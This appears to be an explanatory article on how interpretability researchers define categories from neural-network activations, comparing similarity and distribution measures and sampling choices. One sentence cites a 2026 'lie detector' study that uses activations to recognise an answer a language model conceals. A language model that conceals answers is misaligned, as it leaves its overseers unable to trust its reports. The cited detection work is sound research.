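# Defining categories inside neural networks by comparing distributions of activations

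## What a category inside a network is and how activations are recorded

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called its activations, from the list it receives. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, record activations for many inputs and compare them, partly to find categories. If a language model computes nearly the same activations for "pear" and "plum" but quite different ones for "hammer", that is some reason to say that the model groups the two fruits together, even though nobody gave it a list of fruits.

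How good a reason this is depends on what the researcher recorded, what "nearly the same" means, and what one takes a category to be.

### The input-by-neuron table

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Each position in the list is a neuron, meaning one coordinate of the layer's output. The whole list is the token's activation pattern at that layer.

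Stacking the patterns gives a table, which Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Their survey is about comparing two such tables, from two networks or two layers, but a single table is enough to look for categories. Researchers usually assume that the order of the columns is arbitrary, and shuffling them changes neither the distance nor the angle between any two rows.

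Here is a small table with invented numbers. The label column does not come from the network; a person added it.

| Input | Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | fruit | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| pear | fruit | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| plum | fruit | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| hammer | tool | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| saw | tool | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| wrench | tool | 3.4 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Comparing two inputs means comparing their rows. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ignores their lengths. It is 0.98 for "plum" and "pear" and 0.85 for "plum" and "hammer". Neuroscientists use the same calculation on brain recordings. *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019) applies it to firing rates recorded from a monkey's visual cortex. The cosine between the two lists of firing rates for each pair of images goes into a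 similarity matrix, and a layer of an artificial network yields a second matrix for the same images.

Comparing two neurons means comparing their columns. Neurons 2 and 3 have a correlation of −0.97 over the six words, so their activations reflect almost the same distinction with opposite signs. Counting them as two findings would count that distinction twice.

We can also compare two groups of rows, which requires the labels. A neuron's values across the fruit rows form its conditional distribution for the label "fruit", and its values across the tool rows form its conditional distribution for the label "tool".

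As a running example of such a comparison, suppose that neuron 1, an invented neuron, is recorded over a much larger set of words. Its values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) within each category, with a mean of 2.0 for fruit words and 3.0 for tool words. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a value from its mean, is 0.5 for both. The means are two standard deviations apart, but the curves overlap, with about 16% of the fruit words above the midpoint of 2.5 and about 16% of the tool words below it. Neuron 1 therefore tends to be higher for tool words, even though it is not higher for "hammer" than for "plum".

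### Three senses of "category"

The word "category" can mean the set of inputs that strongly activate one neuron, which can be read from a single column of the table. *Neuropsychology of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It treats membership as a matter of degree, so a token with a higher average activation in a neuron belongs more fully to that neuron's category. The paper takes an example from Bills and colleagues, who catalogued the model's neurons in 2023. Some neurons react to repeated tokens, and they react more strongly the more repetition there is. A graded category seems sensible for such a neuron, but less so for neuron 1 in the table, whose four highest inputs are "wrench", "saw", "plum" and "hammer". A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated kinds of input is called polysemantic,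 and its category is a mixture of those kinds, though *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes neurons in which the level of activation separates one kind from the rest.

A category can also be a set of inputs whose whole activation patterns lie close together. This definition compares rows, and it puts "plum" back among the fruits. The two definitions can disagree because rotating the space of activation patterns changes the numbers in each column but preserves every distance and angle between rows, as Klabunde and colleagues note of all such transformations. The rotation therefore changes the list of inputs that drive neuron 1 while leaving groups of neighbouring patterns intact. Anyone who builds categories from single neurons is assuming that the neurons are the axes that matter, out of all those one could draw through the space.

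The last kind of set is the human label set, a list such as "fruit" or "adjective" that somebody drew up without looking at the network. The term "neural category" applies only to the sets that come from one neuron or from whole patterns, because these contain inputs that a network or a part of it responds to alike. Whether a neural category matches a human label has to be tested.

Clusters often match meaning only partly. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) studies the static embeddings of RoBERTa-base, the vectors the model looks up for each token before it uses any context. The study used the k-means algorithm to sort these vectors into 200 clusters by distance, and set 74 aside as uninteresting. Of the rest, a large number followed meaning, but many held only capitalised words, only adjectives, or only words ending in "-ing" or "-ed". Vectors may therefore lie close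 together because their words share an ending.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) measured how closely clusters of model embeddings match human categories. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, clustered the embeddings of more than 40 models, and scored the overlap with adjusted mutual information, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Static embeddings averaged about 0.45. The match was worse within categories, where most models' correlation with people's ratings of how typical each item is stayed below 0.2.

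### Prototypes, exemplars and Goodman's objection

Those typicality ratings come from a long debate in psychology about what makes things members of the same category. The older view was that every category has a definition, a set of properties that all members and only members have. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 everyday things, 20 from each of six categories. Four categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and two had none. For fruit, the shared attribute was "you eat it", which is also true of many other things. Members had overlapping attributes instead, and people rated the items that shared the most with the rest as the best examples. Among fruit, orange was rated highest and olive lowest. On this view, a category has a centre, called the prototype, and membership weakens gradually with distance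 from it.

*Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) models a category using remembered examples instead of a centre. A person compares a new item with these examples, and the probability of calling it an A is its summed similarity to the stored As divided by its summed similarity to all stored examples. Similarities on separate dimensions are multiplied, so one large mismatch can make the overall similarity low. For example, a mannequin resembles a human being in many respects, but people don't classify it as one.

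In the table of activations, the prototype corresponds to the centroid, the mean activation pattern of a group of inputs, and a new input goes to the group with the nearest centroid. The exemplar model corresponds to keeping all the rows and comparing a new input with each of them. If a group consists of two separate clumps, its centroid lies in the empty space between them, but comparison with stored rows still works well for such groups.

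Both ideas also depend on similarity, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman thought could not support such ideas. In 1972 he called it "invidious, insidious, a pretender, an imposter, a quack". *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) quotes this line and then tries to answer it. Goodman argued that any two things share an unlimited number of properties and differ in an unlimited number, so "A is similar to B" has no content until someone says in what respect. If Mary says that John is like Bill, the hearer learns something only when she adds that both are keen chess players, and the comparison then adds nothing to that fact. Psychological evidence partly supports him, since people judge a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when the context is pets than when no context is stated.

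The standard reply is that one can write the respects down. Nosofsky (1989), in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, does it with attention weights. Each item is a point with a value x on every dimension m, and the distance between items i and j is

d = ( Σ w_m · |x_im − x_jm|^r )^(1/r)

The weights w_m lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The distance is the sum of the weighted differences when r = 1 and a weighted straight-line distance when r = 2. Similarity decays exponentially with the distance or its square.

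The weights determine the respect in which stimuli are similar. Nosofsky's stimuli were semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Suppose semicircle P differs from Q by one step of angle and from R by two steps of size. With r = 1 and equal weights of 0.5, P is 0.5 from Q and 1.0 from R, so it is grouped with Q. If the weight of angle rises to 0.9 and the weight of size falls to 0.1, the distances become 0.9 and 0.2, and P is grouped with R even though the stimuli are the same. In the experiment, one group of students named the exact size and angle of each semicircle, and their confusions determined the positions of the points. Other groups sorted the same semicircles by four different rules, and the model predicted their sorting accurately when its weights could be adjusted for each rule. The fit covers only the students who had learned the task well, which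 in the angle condition meant 41 out of 83. Nosofsky and Johansen later stated more generally that similarity depends on context and changes systematically with attention.

A follower of Goodman can accept all of this and reply that the weights now explain the judgements. Medin and colleagues take this point seriously, and argue that the respects in which things are compared come partly from the act of comparison itself. The question is hard to settle in humans because an experimenter has to infer the weights from the same judgements the weights are meant to explain.

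Networks have one advantage here, since anyone who has the model can read its weights. A neuron in the networks discussed here computes Σ w_j · x_j + a from its inputs x_j and passes the sum through a fixed curve. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on GPT-2 XL, describes each w_j as selective attention to one input dimension. This supplies the respect in which Goodman would have us compare two tokens, namely how strongly they activate the neuron. But the analogy with Nosofsky's model is loose, because his weights are never negative and apply to the difference between two items, whereas a neuron's weights may be negative and produce a score for one item at a time. Two tokens can therefore get the same score for different reasons, one because of a large value on the third dimension and the other because of a large value on the eighth.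 Equal activation then does not imply similar inputs, which fits the GPT-2 XL finding that tokens with close activation values are often not close by cosine similarity. Someone also still has to work out what a high score on the neuron means.

Other methods weight the columns of the same table differently. One is a probe, a classifier trained to predict a label from activation patterns. If the probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the patterns contain information about the label, whether or not the network uses that information.

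A feature direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. They treat the projection of an input's activation pattern onto this vector as the strength of the concept in that input. One simple way to find a feature direction, called the difference in means, is to subtract one group's centroid from another's.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model trained to rebuild each activation pattern as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its training uses no labels, so a person or another model has to inspect the inputs that activate each direction and decide what, if anything, the direction stands for.

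### What to record

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each by Pichat and colleagues' count, so its complete table would have 307,200 columns, and a million tokens of text would fill more than 300 billion cells. Researchers therefore cut the table down before they compare anything, and their choice of what to cut partly determines the result.

The first choice is which layer to record. According to earlier work that Pichat and colleagues review, early layers respond more to the form of words, and deeper layers more to syntax and meaning. Their own data come only from layers 0 and 1, so any categories they find are categories of early processing. The second choice is what to record within a layer. The 6,400 neurons are units of the layer's feed-forward part, while the vector that passes from one layer to the next has 1,600 coordinates, and studies may use "neurons" for either. Some studies,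 including that of Shani and colleagues, record every layer and report the best one. Their agreement with human categories rises from about 0.45 for static embeddings to a peak of about 0.55. Because the layer is chosen by this same score, the peak slightly overstates the agreement.

A sentence yields one pattern per token, so the researcher also has to decide whether to represent the input by the last token, the token of interest, or an average over all of them. This matters especially in GPT-type models, where the computation at each position uses only that token and the ones before it. In "the bat flew out of the cave", the pattern at "bat" can't reflect the later words that rule out a baseball bat. The pattern at the last token can reflect the whole sentence, but it also reflects the word "cave" itself. Shani and colleagues report that their results held up under different prompts and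 different ways of pooling positions, which is reassuring for lists of common nouns but may not carry over to ambiguous words.

One can also keep a separate row for every occurrence of a token, or average over its contexts and keep one row per token. Pichat and colleagues average. They argue that tokens with a high average are less sensitive to context, but concede that this is also a limitation, because some neurons respond to a word only in certain contexts. Averaging also makes groups look less spread out than they are. Suppose that in the running example half of the variance of neuron 1 within each group comes from differences between words and half from differences between the contexts of a single word. Averaging over many contexts removes the half that comes from context. The standard deviation falls from 0.5 to about 0.35, so the same gap between fruit and tools grows from 2 standard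 deviations to 2.8, even though the network is unchanged.

Perhaps the most consequential choice is whether to keep only the top activations or the full range. Bills and colleagues recorded activations over a large sample of text, then gave GPT-4 the five sequences with the highest activations for a neuron and had it explain the neuron. Pichat and colleagues fairly object that five sequences may show only a small part of what a neuron responds to, and they use the 100 tokens with the highest average activation instead. That is still only about 0.2% of a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. In the running example, if we record neuron 1 on 1,000 fruit words and 1,000 tool words and keep the 100 highest values, on average fewer than one will come from a fruit word. The neuron would seem to respond only to tool words, even though its mean activation for fruit words is 2.0.

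The last choice is the corpus, the collection of text from which the rows come. Bills and colleagues drew theirs at random from the internet text on which the model had trained. A narrower corpus can leave out the inputs that a neuron responds to most strongly, and changing only the corpus can change the results. For example, the word "date" is on the list of fruits that Rosch and Mervis gave their students. It would mostly mean the fruit in a corpus of recipes but nearly always a day in a corpus of news reports, so its average pattern would differ between the two.

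## Choosing a measure of similarity

Finding categories in the table of activations requires a measure of how similar two rows, or two groups of rows, are. Many formulas can measure this, but each is insensitive to some differences, such as those in the overall strength of a pattern or the scale of a neuron. Two patterns can therefore be almost identical by one formula and unrelated by another.

### Comparing two patterns

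Let x and y be two activation patterns, and let x_i be the value of neuron i in x. Cosine similarity is

cos(x, y) = Σ x_i · y_i / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖)

where ‖x‖ = √(Σ x_i²) is the length of x. The cosine is 1 for patterns that point the same way, 0 for patterns at right angles and −1 for opposite patterns. Since length does not count, (10, 1, 0) and (20, 2, 0) have a cosine of exactly 1. This is useful if the direction of a pattern reflects what the input is and the length only reflects how strongly the network responds. It is useless for a single neuron, where any two positive values have a cosine of 1.

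Pearson correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting from each pattern its own average over the neurons. It ignores a pattern's length and any constant added to every neuron. Ignoring the constant is slightly odd when comparing rows of the table, because the average over neurons depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the space can change the Pearson correlations, though not the cosines. The correlation of −0.97 between two columns in the earlier table does not have this problem, since it uses each neuron's average over the inputs.

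Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

d(x, y) = √(Σ (x_i − y_i)²)

Euclidean distance takes the lengths of the patterns into account, so (10, 1, 0) and (20, 2, 0) are about 10 apart. If all patterns have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2·cos(x, y), so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank pairs identically. Euclidean distance ignores how much each neuron normally varies, so a difference of 1 counts the same on a neuron whose activation ranges over hundreds as on one whose activation hardly ever changes.

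Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix C, which contains the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair:

D(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − y))

If the neurons are uncorrelated, Mahalanobis distance divides each difference by that neuron's standard deviation. In the running example, neuron 1's means for fruit and tool words (2.0 and 3.0) are 1.0 apart in Euclidean distance and 2.0 apart in Mahalanobis distance. That uses the variance within each group, 0.25. With the variance of all the words together, 0.5, the distance would be 1.4, so it helps to state which covariance was used. Correlations also affect the distance. If two neurons each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, inputs that differ by (1, 1) are about 1.0 apart, while inputs that differ by (1, −1) are about 4.5 apart, because these neurons rarely vary in opposite directions.

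Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the activations, if C is recomputed afterwards. But it magnifies differences in directions where activations barely vary, and some of those differences may be noise.

### When a few neurons dominate

The patterns (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) agree on the first neuron and have no overlap on the other two, yet their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. All of it comes from the first neuron, because the products for the other two are zero. Pearson correlation is almost as high, at 0.98. If the first neuron is close to 10 for every input and the others stay small, every pair of inputs has a cosine near 1, so a value of 0.99 is no evidence that these two belong in the same category.

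Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this problem in real language models. They split the cosine into contributions from single neurons (here, the 768 coordinates of the hidden state) and averaged these over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single neuron contributed about 99% of the average cosine, which was 0.89 in one layer and 0.98 in the other. One to five neurons also dominated the average cosine in the later layers of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

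A neuron that has nearly the same large value for every input raises all the cosines without changing their order much. A neuron that also varies a lot does more harm, because it determines which pairs come out as similar. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top neuron and recalculated the cosines. The new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones in layer 11 of BERT, and 2.8% in the last layer of XLNet. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

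They also set single neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the neurons that dominate the cosine barely changed the predictions, so the cosine there mostly reflected something the predictions hardly depended on. It partly reflected punctuation and position, since the dominant neurons had distinctive values for full stops and for the first token of a text.

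The size of the largest activations varies widely among more recent models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but a maximum of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests whether the huge values are a side effect of one vector serving too many purposes. The study trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected channel for their answer, and the huge values reappeared in that channel, again at the first token. The paper takes this as a sign that the values have a function. Even if they do, a value that is large at the first token of every text does little to distinguish categories such as fruit and tools.

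The first token is a particular problem when averaging over positions. If the first of ten tokens has a value of 8,000 on some neuron and the rest are near zero, the average is still about 800. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in Qwen2 and Phi-3, where the averaged patterns of almost any two words had a cosine of about 1.000 until the researchers left out the first position. Image models have a similar problem. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) traces the high cosines between outlier tokens from different images to large values in the same few coordinates.

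Two quick checks show whether one shared direction dominates a layer's patterns. The first is the average cosine between random pairs of patterns. The second is the length of the mean pattern divided by the mean length of the patterns. Either value is near 1 if one direction dominates and near 0 if the patterns spread evenly in all directions. For the two patterns above, the second check gives 0.998. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses both checks, with 10,000 random pairs for the first.

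GPT-2 would do badly on such a check. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages all occurrences of each token into a centroid. In GPT-2's last layer, the distance from a typical centroid to the mean of all centroids is only 0.3 times the length of that mean. Two centroids that deviate from the mean in perpendicular directions have nothing in common beyond what all tokens share, but their cosine similarity is about 0.92.

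One remedy is centring, which means subtracting the mean pattern before taking cosines, but the result depends on which mean we subtract. The mean of our two patterns is (10, 0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of −1. Any two distinct patterns become exact opposites when we subtract their midpoint, so this cosine is not evidence of a meaningful opposition. If the mean instead comes from a broad sample of inputs and is, say, (10, 0, 0), the cosine is 0, which fairly describes two patterns that share only what every input shares.

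*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves the general version. Suppose K patterns have equal length after we subtract their mean. The centred patterns sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length is the sum of the K individual squared lengths and all the dot products between different patterns, so the average cosine between different patterns must be −1/(K − 1), whatever the patterns are. The paper withdraws evidence from its own earlier report for this reason.

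The same identity probably explains much of a result in *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), where centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centroids from 0.362 to 0.002 in the language model Pythia-160m, and from 0.298 to −0.001 in the image model DinoV2. The high values before centring show a shared offset. The values near zero afterwards are roughly what the identity predicts for a large number of centroids, so they are weak evidence that the centroids spread evenly. The differences in cosine between pairs remain informative after centring.

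Centring removes a constant offset but leaves a neuron's variance as it was. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore recommend standardising, which also divides by the standard deviation:

z_i = (x_i − mean of neuron i) / (standard deviation of neuron i)

They compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity from four datasets. Standardising improved the agreement in every layer except BERT's early ones, while centring alone improved it only slightly in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Replacing the values in each pattern with their ranks, which gives Spearman correlation, improved the agreement in every layer, though often by less than standardising did.

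Standardising can matter just as much for recent models. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's activations to try to recognise an answer the model is concealing. On Gemma-3, standardising raised the method's recognition score from 0.389 to 0.735. One drawback is that standardising gives every neuron equal weight, including those that contribute mostly noise. Another is that a neuron that almost never varies needs special treatment, because the formula divides by a number close to zero.

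Another objection is that the scale of a neuron may be arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple recommendation models, which give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. We can multiply the first coordinate by 3 for all items and divide it by 3 for all users without changing any predictions, but the items are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Under one of the two training objectives they analysed, both versions score equally well. The other objective has a unique solution, though they point out that it need not give the most meaningful similarities.

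Their proof covers only linear models, and they expect, but don't prove, that deep networks have similar or worse problems. Standardising each coordinate would undo this kind of rescaling, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor as the coordinate. But the result would then depend on the choice of axes, since standardising after a rotation gives different cosines. Neither rescaling nor rotation changes Mahalanobis distance, but it needs far more data.

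### Comparing two distributions

To decide whether a neuron distinguishes fruit from tools, we compare the conditional distributions of its values, with density p over fruit words and q over tool words. The table gives the standard measures for neuron 1 before and after multiplying all its values by 10. In the table, a and a′ are the neuron's values for random fruit words, and b and b′ are its values for random tool words.

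| Measure | Definition | Neuron 1 | Neuron 1 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | probability that b > a, counting ties as half | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Overlap | ∫ min(p, q) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence | ∫ p · ln(p/q) | 2 nats | 2 nats |
| Bhattacharyya distance | −ln ∫ √(p · q) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wasserstein-2 distance | smallest root-mean-square move that turns p into q | 1.0 | 10 |
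| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | √(E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 · E k(a, b)) | 0.68 | 0.42 |

An AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.92 means that a randomly chosen tool word has a higher value than a randomly chosen fruit word 92% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 means that neither group tends to be higher, and one near 0 is as informative as one near 1, with the order reversed. AUROC uses only the order of the values, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't detect differences that don't affect which group tends to be higher, such as a difference in spread around the same mean.

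The overlap is the area under both curves. If there are equal numbers of fruit and tool words, the lowest possible error rate for guessing a word's group from neuron 1 is half the overlap, or 16%. A cutoff of 2.5 achieves this rate.

KL divergence measures how strongly, on average, a fruit word's value is evidence for fruit over tools. For each fruit word, we take the logarithm of how much more probable its value is under p than under q, and then average. Two nats (units of the natural logarithm) correspond to a typical factor of e², or about 7, in favour of fruit. The measure is not symmetric. If the standard deviation for tool words were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the divergence would be about 0.8 from fruit to tools and 2.8 from tools to fruit, because a fairly typical tool word would have a value that is extremely rare among fruit words. KL divergence is also infinite if values with some probability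 under p have zero probability under q, which happens easily with histograms that contain empty bins.

Bhattacharyya distance is symmetric and has a simple formula for normal distributions. If two normally distributed groups have the same covariance matrix and the Mahalanobis distance between their means is D, their Bhattacharyya distance is D²/8 and their KL divergence is D²/2. The values in the table, 0.5 and 2, are for D = 2. When the covariances are equal, overlap and the AUROC along the best direction also depend only on D, so all four measures rank pairs of groups identically. The rankings can differ when the groups have different spreads or shapes.

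Wasserstein distance comes from the problem of moving one pile of earth onto another with the least effort. For a single neuron and samples of equal size, we sort both lists of values, pair them by rank and take the root-mean-square difference. Here every fruit value has to move by 1.0, so the distance is 1.0. Unlike AUROC, this measure keeps growing as the groups move further apart, even after they have separated completely. If the tool mean were 5.0 instead of 3.0, AUROC would already be almost 1.00, and raising the mean to 6.0 would barely change it, but the Wasserstein distance would rise from 3.0 to 4.0.

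MMD compares average similarities within the groups to average similarities between them. The table uses the kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2h²) with h = 1, which treats values as similar if they are within about 1 of each other. Increasing the width h to 10 lowers the result for the original neuron from 0.68 to 0.10, because all the words then look similar. MMD has the advantage of working for whole patterns without estimating a density or covariance matrix.

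The last column of the table matters because a neuron's scale can be meaningless. In a network whose units output zero for negative sums and leave positive sums unchanged, you can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's outputs. This rescaling doesn't affect AUROC, overlap, KL divergence or Bhattacharyya distance, but it raises Wasserstein distance tenfold and lowers MMD unless the kernel width grows too. Ranking neurons by Wasserstein distance without standardising them first will therefore partly rank them by scale.

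### How many examples a measure needs

So far we have assumed that the distributions are known exactly, but a researcher has only samples. For one neuron, fairly small samples are enough. An AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.02 with 100 words per group, and about 0.04 with 20. These figures assume that the examples are independent, but tokens from the same text usually aren't.

Whole patterns of activation are much harder to compare. Suppose that a layer has 4,096 neurons and we have 500 examples. After we subtract their mean, the examples span at most 499 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,597 others. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so here it would have to divide by zero. Equivalently, the covariance matrix has no inverse.

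With a few thousand more examples than neurons, the estimated covariance matrix can be inverted, but the inverse may still be inaccurate. If 4,096 independent neurons all have a true variance of 1 and we collect 8,192 examples, random-matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9 across directions. The inverse will then weight some directions more than 30 times as heavily as others, even though their true variances are equal.

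One remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix C with a simpler one:

C_λ = (1 − λ) · C + λ · v · I

Here v is the average variance of the neurons, I is the identity matrix and λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the directions in which the examples did not differ have a tenth of the average variance instead of zero, so the inverse exists. With λ = 1, the distance is Euclidean distance in different units. One can choose λ by testing the distance on examples that were not used to compute C. A cruder option is to keep the variances and ignore the covariances, which is the same as standardising each neuron and then using Euclidean distance.

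Another remedy is to project the patterns onto a smaller number of directions. A covariance matrix for 50 directions has 1,275 distinct entries instead of 8.4 million, and 500 examples are enough to estimate it tolerably well. Researchers often choose the directions with the highest variance, called principal components, but this is risky in a model with a few neurons with huge activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that in the middle layers of such models, one or two components account for 50 to 90% of the variance. The components may then reflect little more than those neurons, and the projection may discard the direction that distinguishes fruit from tools. Standardising first reduces this risk. If researchers use the labels to choose the directions, they need fresh examples for the comparison, because with more neurons than examples some direction will nearly always separate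 the groups perfectly, even with random labels.

Chance differences between samples inflate the distance between centroids, especially when there are many neurons. Suppose two groups of 250 inputs come from the same distribution, and each of 4,096 independent neurons has a standard deviation of 1. The centroids will be about 5.7 apart by chance. If the groups really differed by two standard deviations on one neuron, the distance would be about 6.1. A distance of 6.1 therefore means little unless we compare it with the distance for shuffled labels. MMD estimates can be inflated in the same way, and the usual remedy is to leave out comparisons of an input with itself. The estimate of squared MMD then averages zero when the groups don't differ.

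Overlap and KL divergence are hardly usable for whole activation patterns without assuming a shape for the distributions. A histogram of just ten neurons, with ten bins each, would have ten billion cells.

### Sanity checks for measures that use labels

A separate problem arises when the question is whether a human label describes what a neuron responds to. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat this as a comparison of two columns, one with the neuron's activation for each input and one that says whether the label applies. They give the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of dogs and cats but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. If we ask what share of the active pictures fit the label, "pet" scores 100%, but so does "animal". If we ask what share of the pictures that fit the label activate the neuron, "pet" again scores 100%, but so does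 "dog". Intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs that are both active and labelled by the number that are at least one of the two, is 1 only for "pet". (It is also called the Jaccard coefficient, and it can compare two neurons as well.)

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the correct labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labelled inputs by adding random ones, which makes the concept too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. They applied the tests to 18 measures in eight settings with image and language models. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of both real neurons and simulated ideal ones.

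They also took neurons with a known function, such as the output units of a classifier, and checked how reliably each measure ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and chance is about 0. The table shows some of the results, with the percentages for real neurons.

| Measure | Score falls with labels missing | Score falls with extra labels | Neurons with known function |
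|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| AUROC, with the neuron as the score | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Share of active inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
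| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |

The first four measures passed, along with the F1 score, which always ranks labels in the same order as intersection over union. Cosine here means the cosine between two columns, so this result doesn't support using the cosine between two activation patterns. Oikarinen and colleagues have reservations about cosine even for columns because it is sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Spearman correlation, which worked well between patterns, does very badly here. Its score depends mostly on the large majority of inputs that neither activate the neuron nor fit the label.

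AUROC fails mainly because it barely drops when a rare concept is missing labels. Suppose a neuron is active for 20 inputs out of 10,000 and a perfect label covers the same 20. If we delete half of the labels, ten active inputs join 9,980 inactive ones in the unlabelled group, and AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.9995. Pearson correlation falls to 0.71 and intersection over union to 0.5. AUROC reacts more when the concept is common. With 1,000 active inputs out of 2,000, the same deletion lowers it to 0.83.

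The AUROC of 0.92 for neuron 1 is still correct, but it measures only how well the neuron separates fruit words from tool words, regardless of how common each group is. If only one word in a thousand were a tool word and all the others had the same distribution as fruit words, AUROC would still be 0.92, but only about one in 190 words with activations above the midpoint of 2.5 would be a tool word. Calling neuron 1 a tool neuron because of its AUROC would therefore be misleading. The same is true of overlap, KL divergence and the other measures in the previous table, none of which account for how common the groups are.

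The choice of inputs can make even a good measure unreliable. Pearson correlation passed both tests on random samples, but when half the sample came from the highest activations, adding extra labels lowered its score in only 60% of cases. Bills and colleagues used this kind of sampling to evaluate their explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Such sampling makes the correlation behave more like the share of active inputs that fit the label, which cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal". Correcting for the uneven sampling would avoid this problem.

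Passing the tests is necessary but doesn't prove that a measure is good. The ranking on neurons with a known function comes mostly from output units, and hidden neurons may behave differently.

### Fisher information

All the measures so far compare two separate things. Fisher information describes what happens at a single point, namely how sharply a distribution changes when the input changes slightly. Let x be a position along some continuous series of inputs, such as pictures that gradually turn from a 4 into a 9, and let r be the network's activation pattern, which includes some random noise. The Fisher information of the activations is

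F_code(x) = −∫ (∂² ln P(r|x) / ∂x²) · P(r|x) dr

For a single neuron with constant noise, the Fisher information F_code is the squared slope of the neuron's mean response divided by the noise variance. If the mean rises by 2 per unit of x and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, then F_code = 4/0.25 = 16. No unbiased estimate of x from the neuron can have a standard error below 1/√16, or 0.25. For small δ, the KL divergence between the distributions at x and x + δ is approximately F_code·δ²/2.

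Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, define a second quantity for the categories themselves. It measures how fast the probability of each category y changes with x:

F_cat(x) = Σ P′(y|x)² / P(y|x)

For two categories, F_cat equals P(1|x) · P(2|x) · L′(x)², where L is the logarithm of the odds. In the running example, let x be the value of neuron 1 and assume that fruit and tool words are equally common. The log odds of "tool" are then 4·(x − 2.5), so L′(x) = 4. A small change in the neuron's value matters most at the boundary of 2.5, where the category is most uncertain. Both probabilities are one half there, so F_cat = 0.25 · 16 = 4. It falls to 1.7 at the fruit mean of 2.0 and to 0.3 at 1.5.

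Their main result connects the two. For a wide network with little noise, the information that the activations carry about the category is the information available from x minus a loss,

loss = ½ ∫ (F_cat(x) / F_code(x)) · P(x) dx

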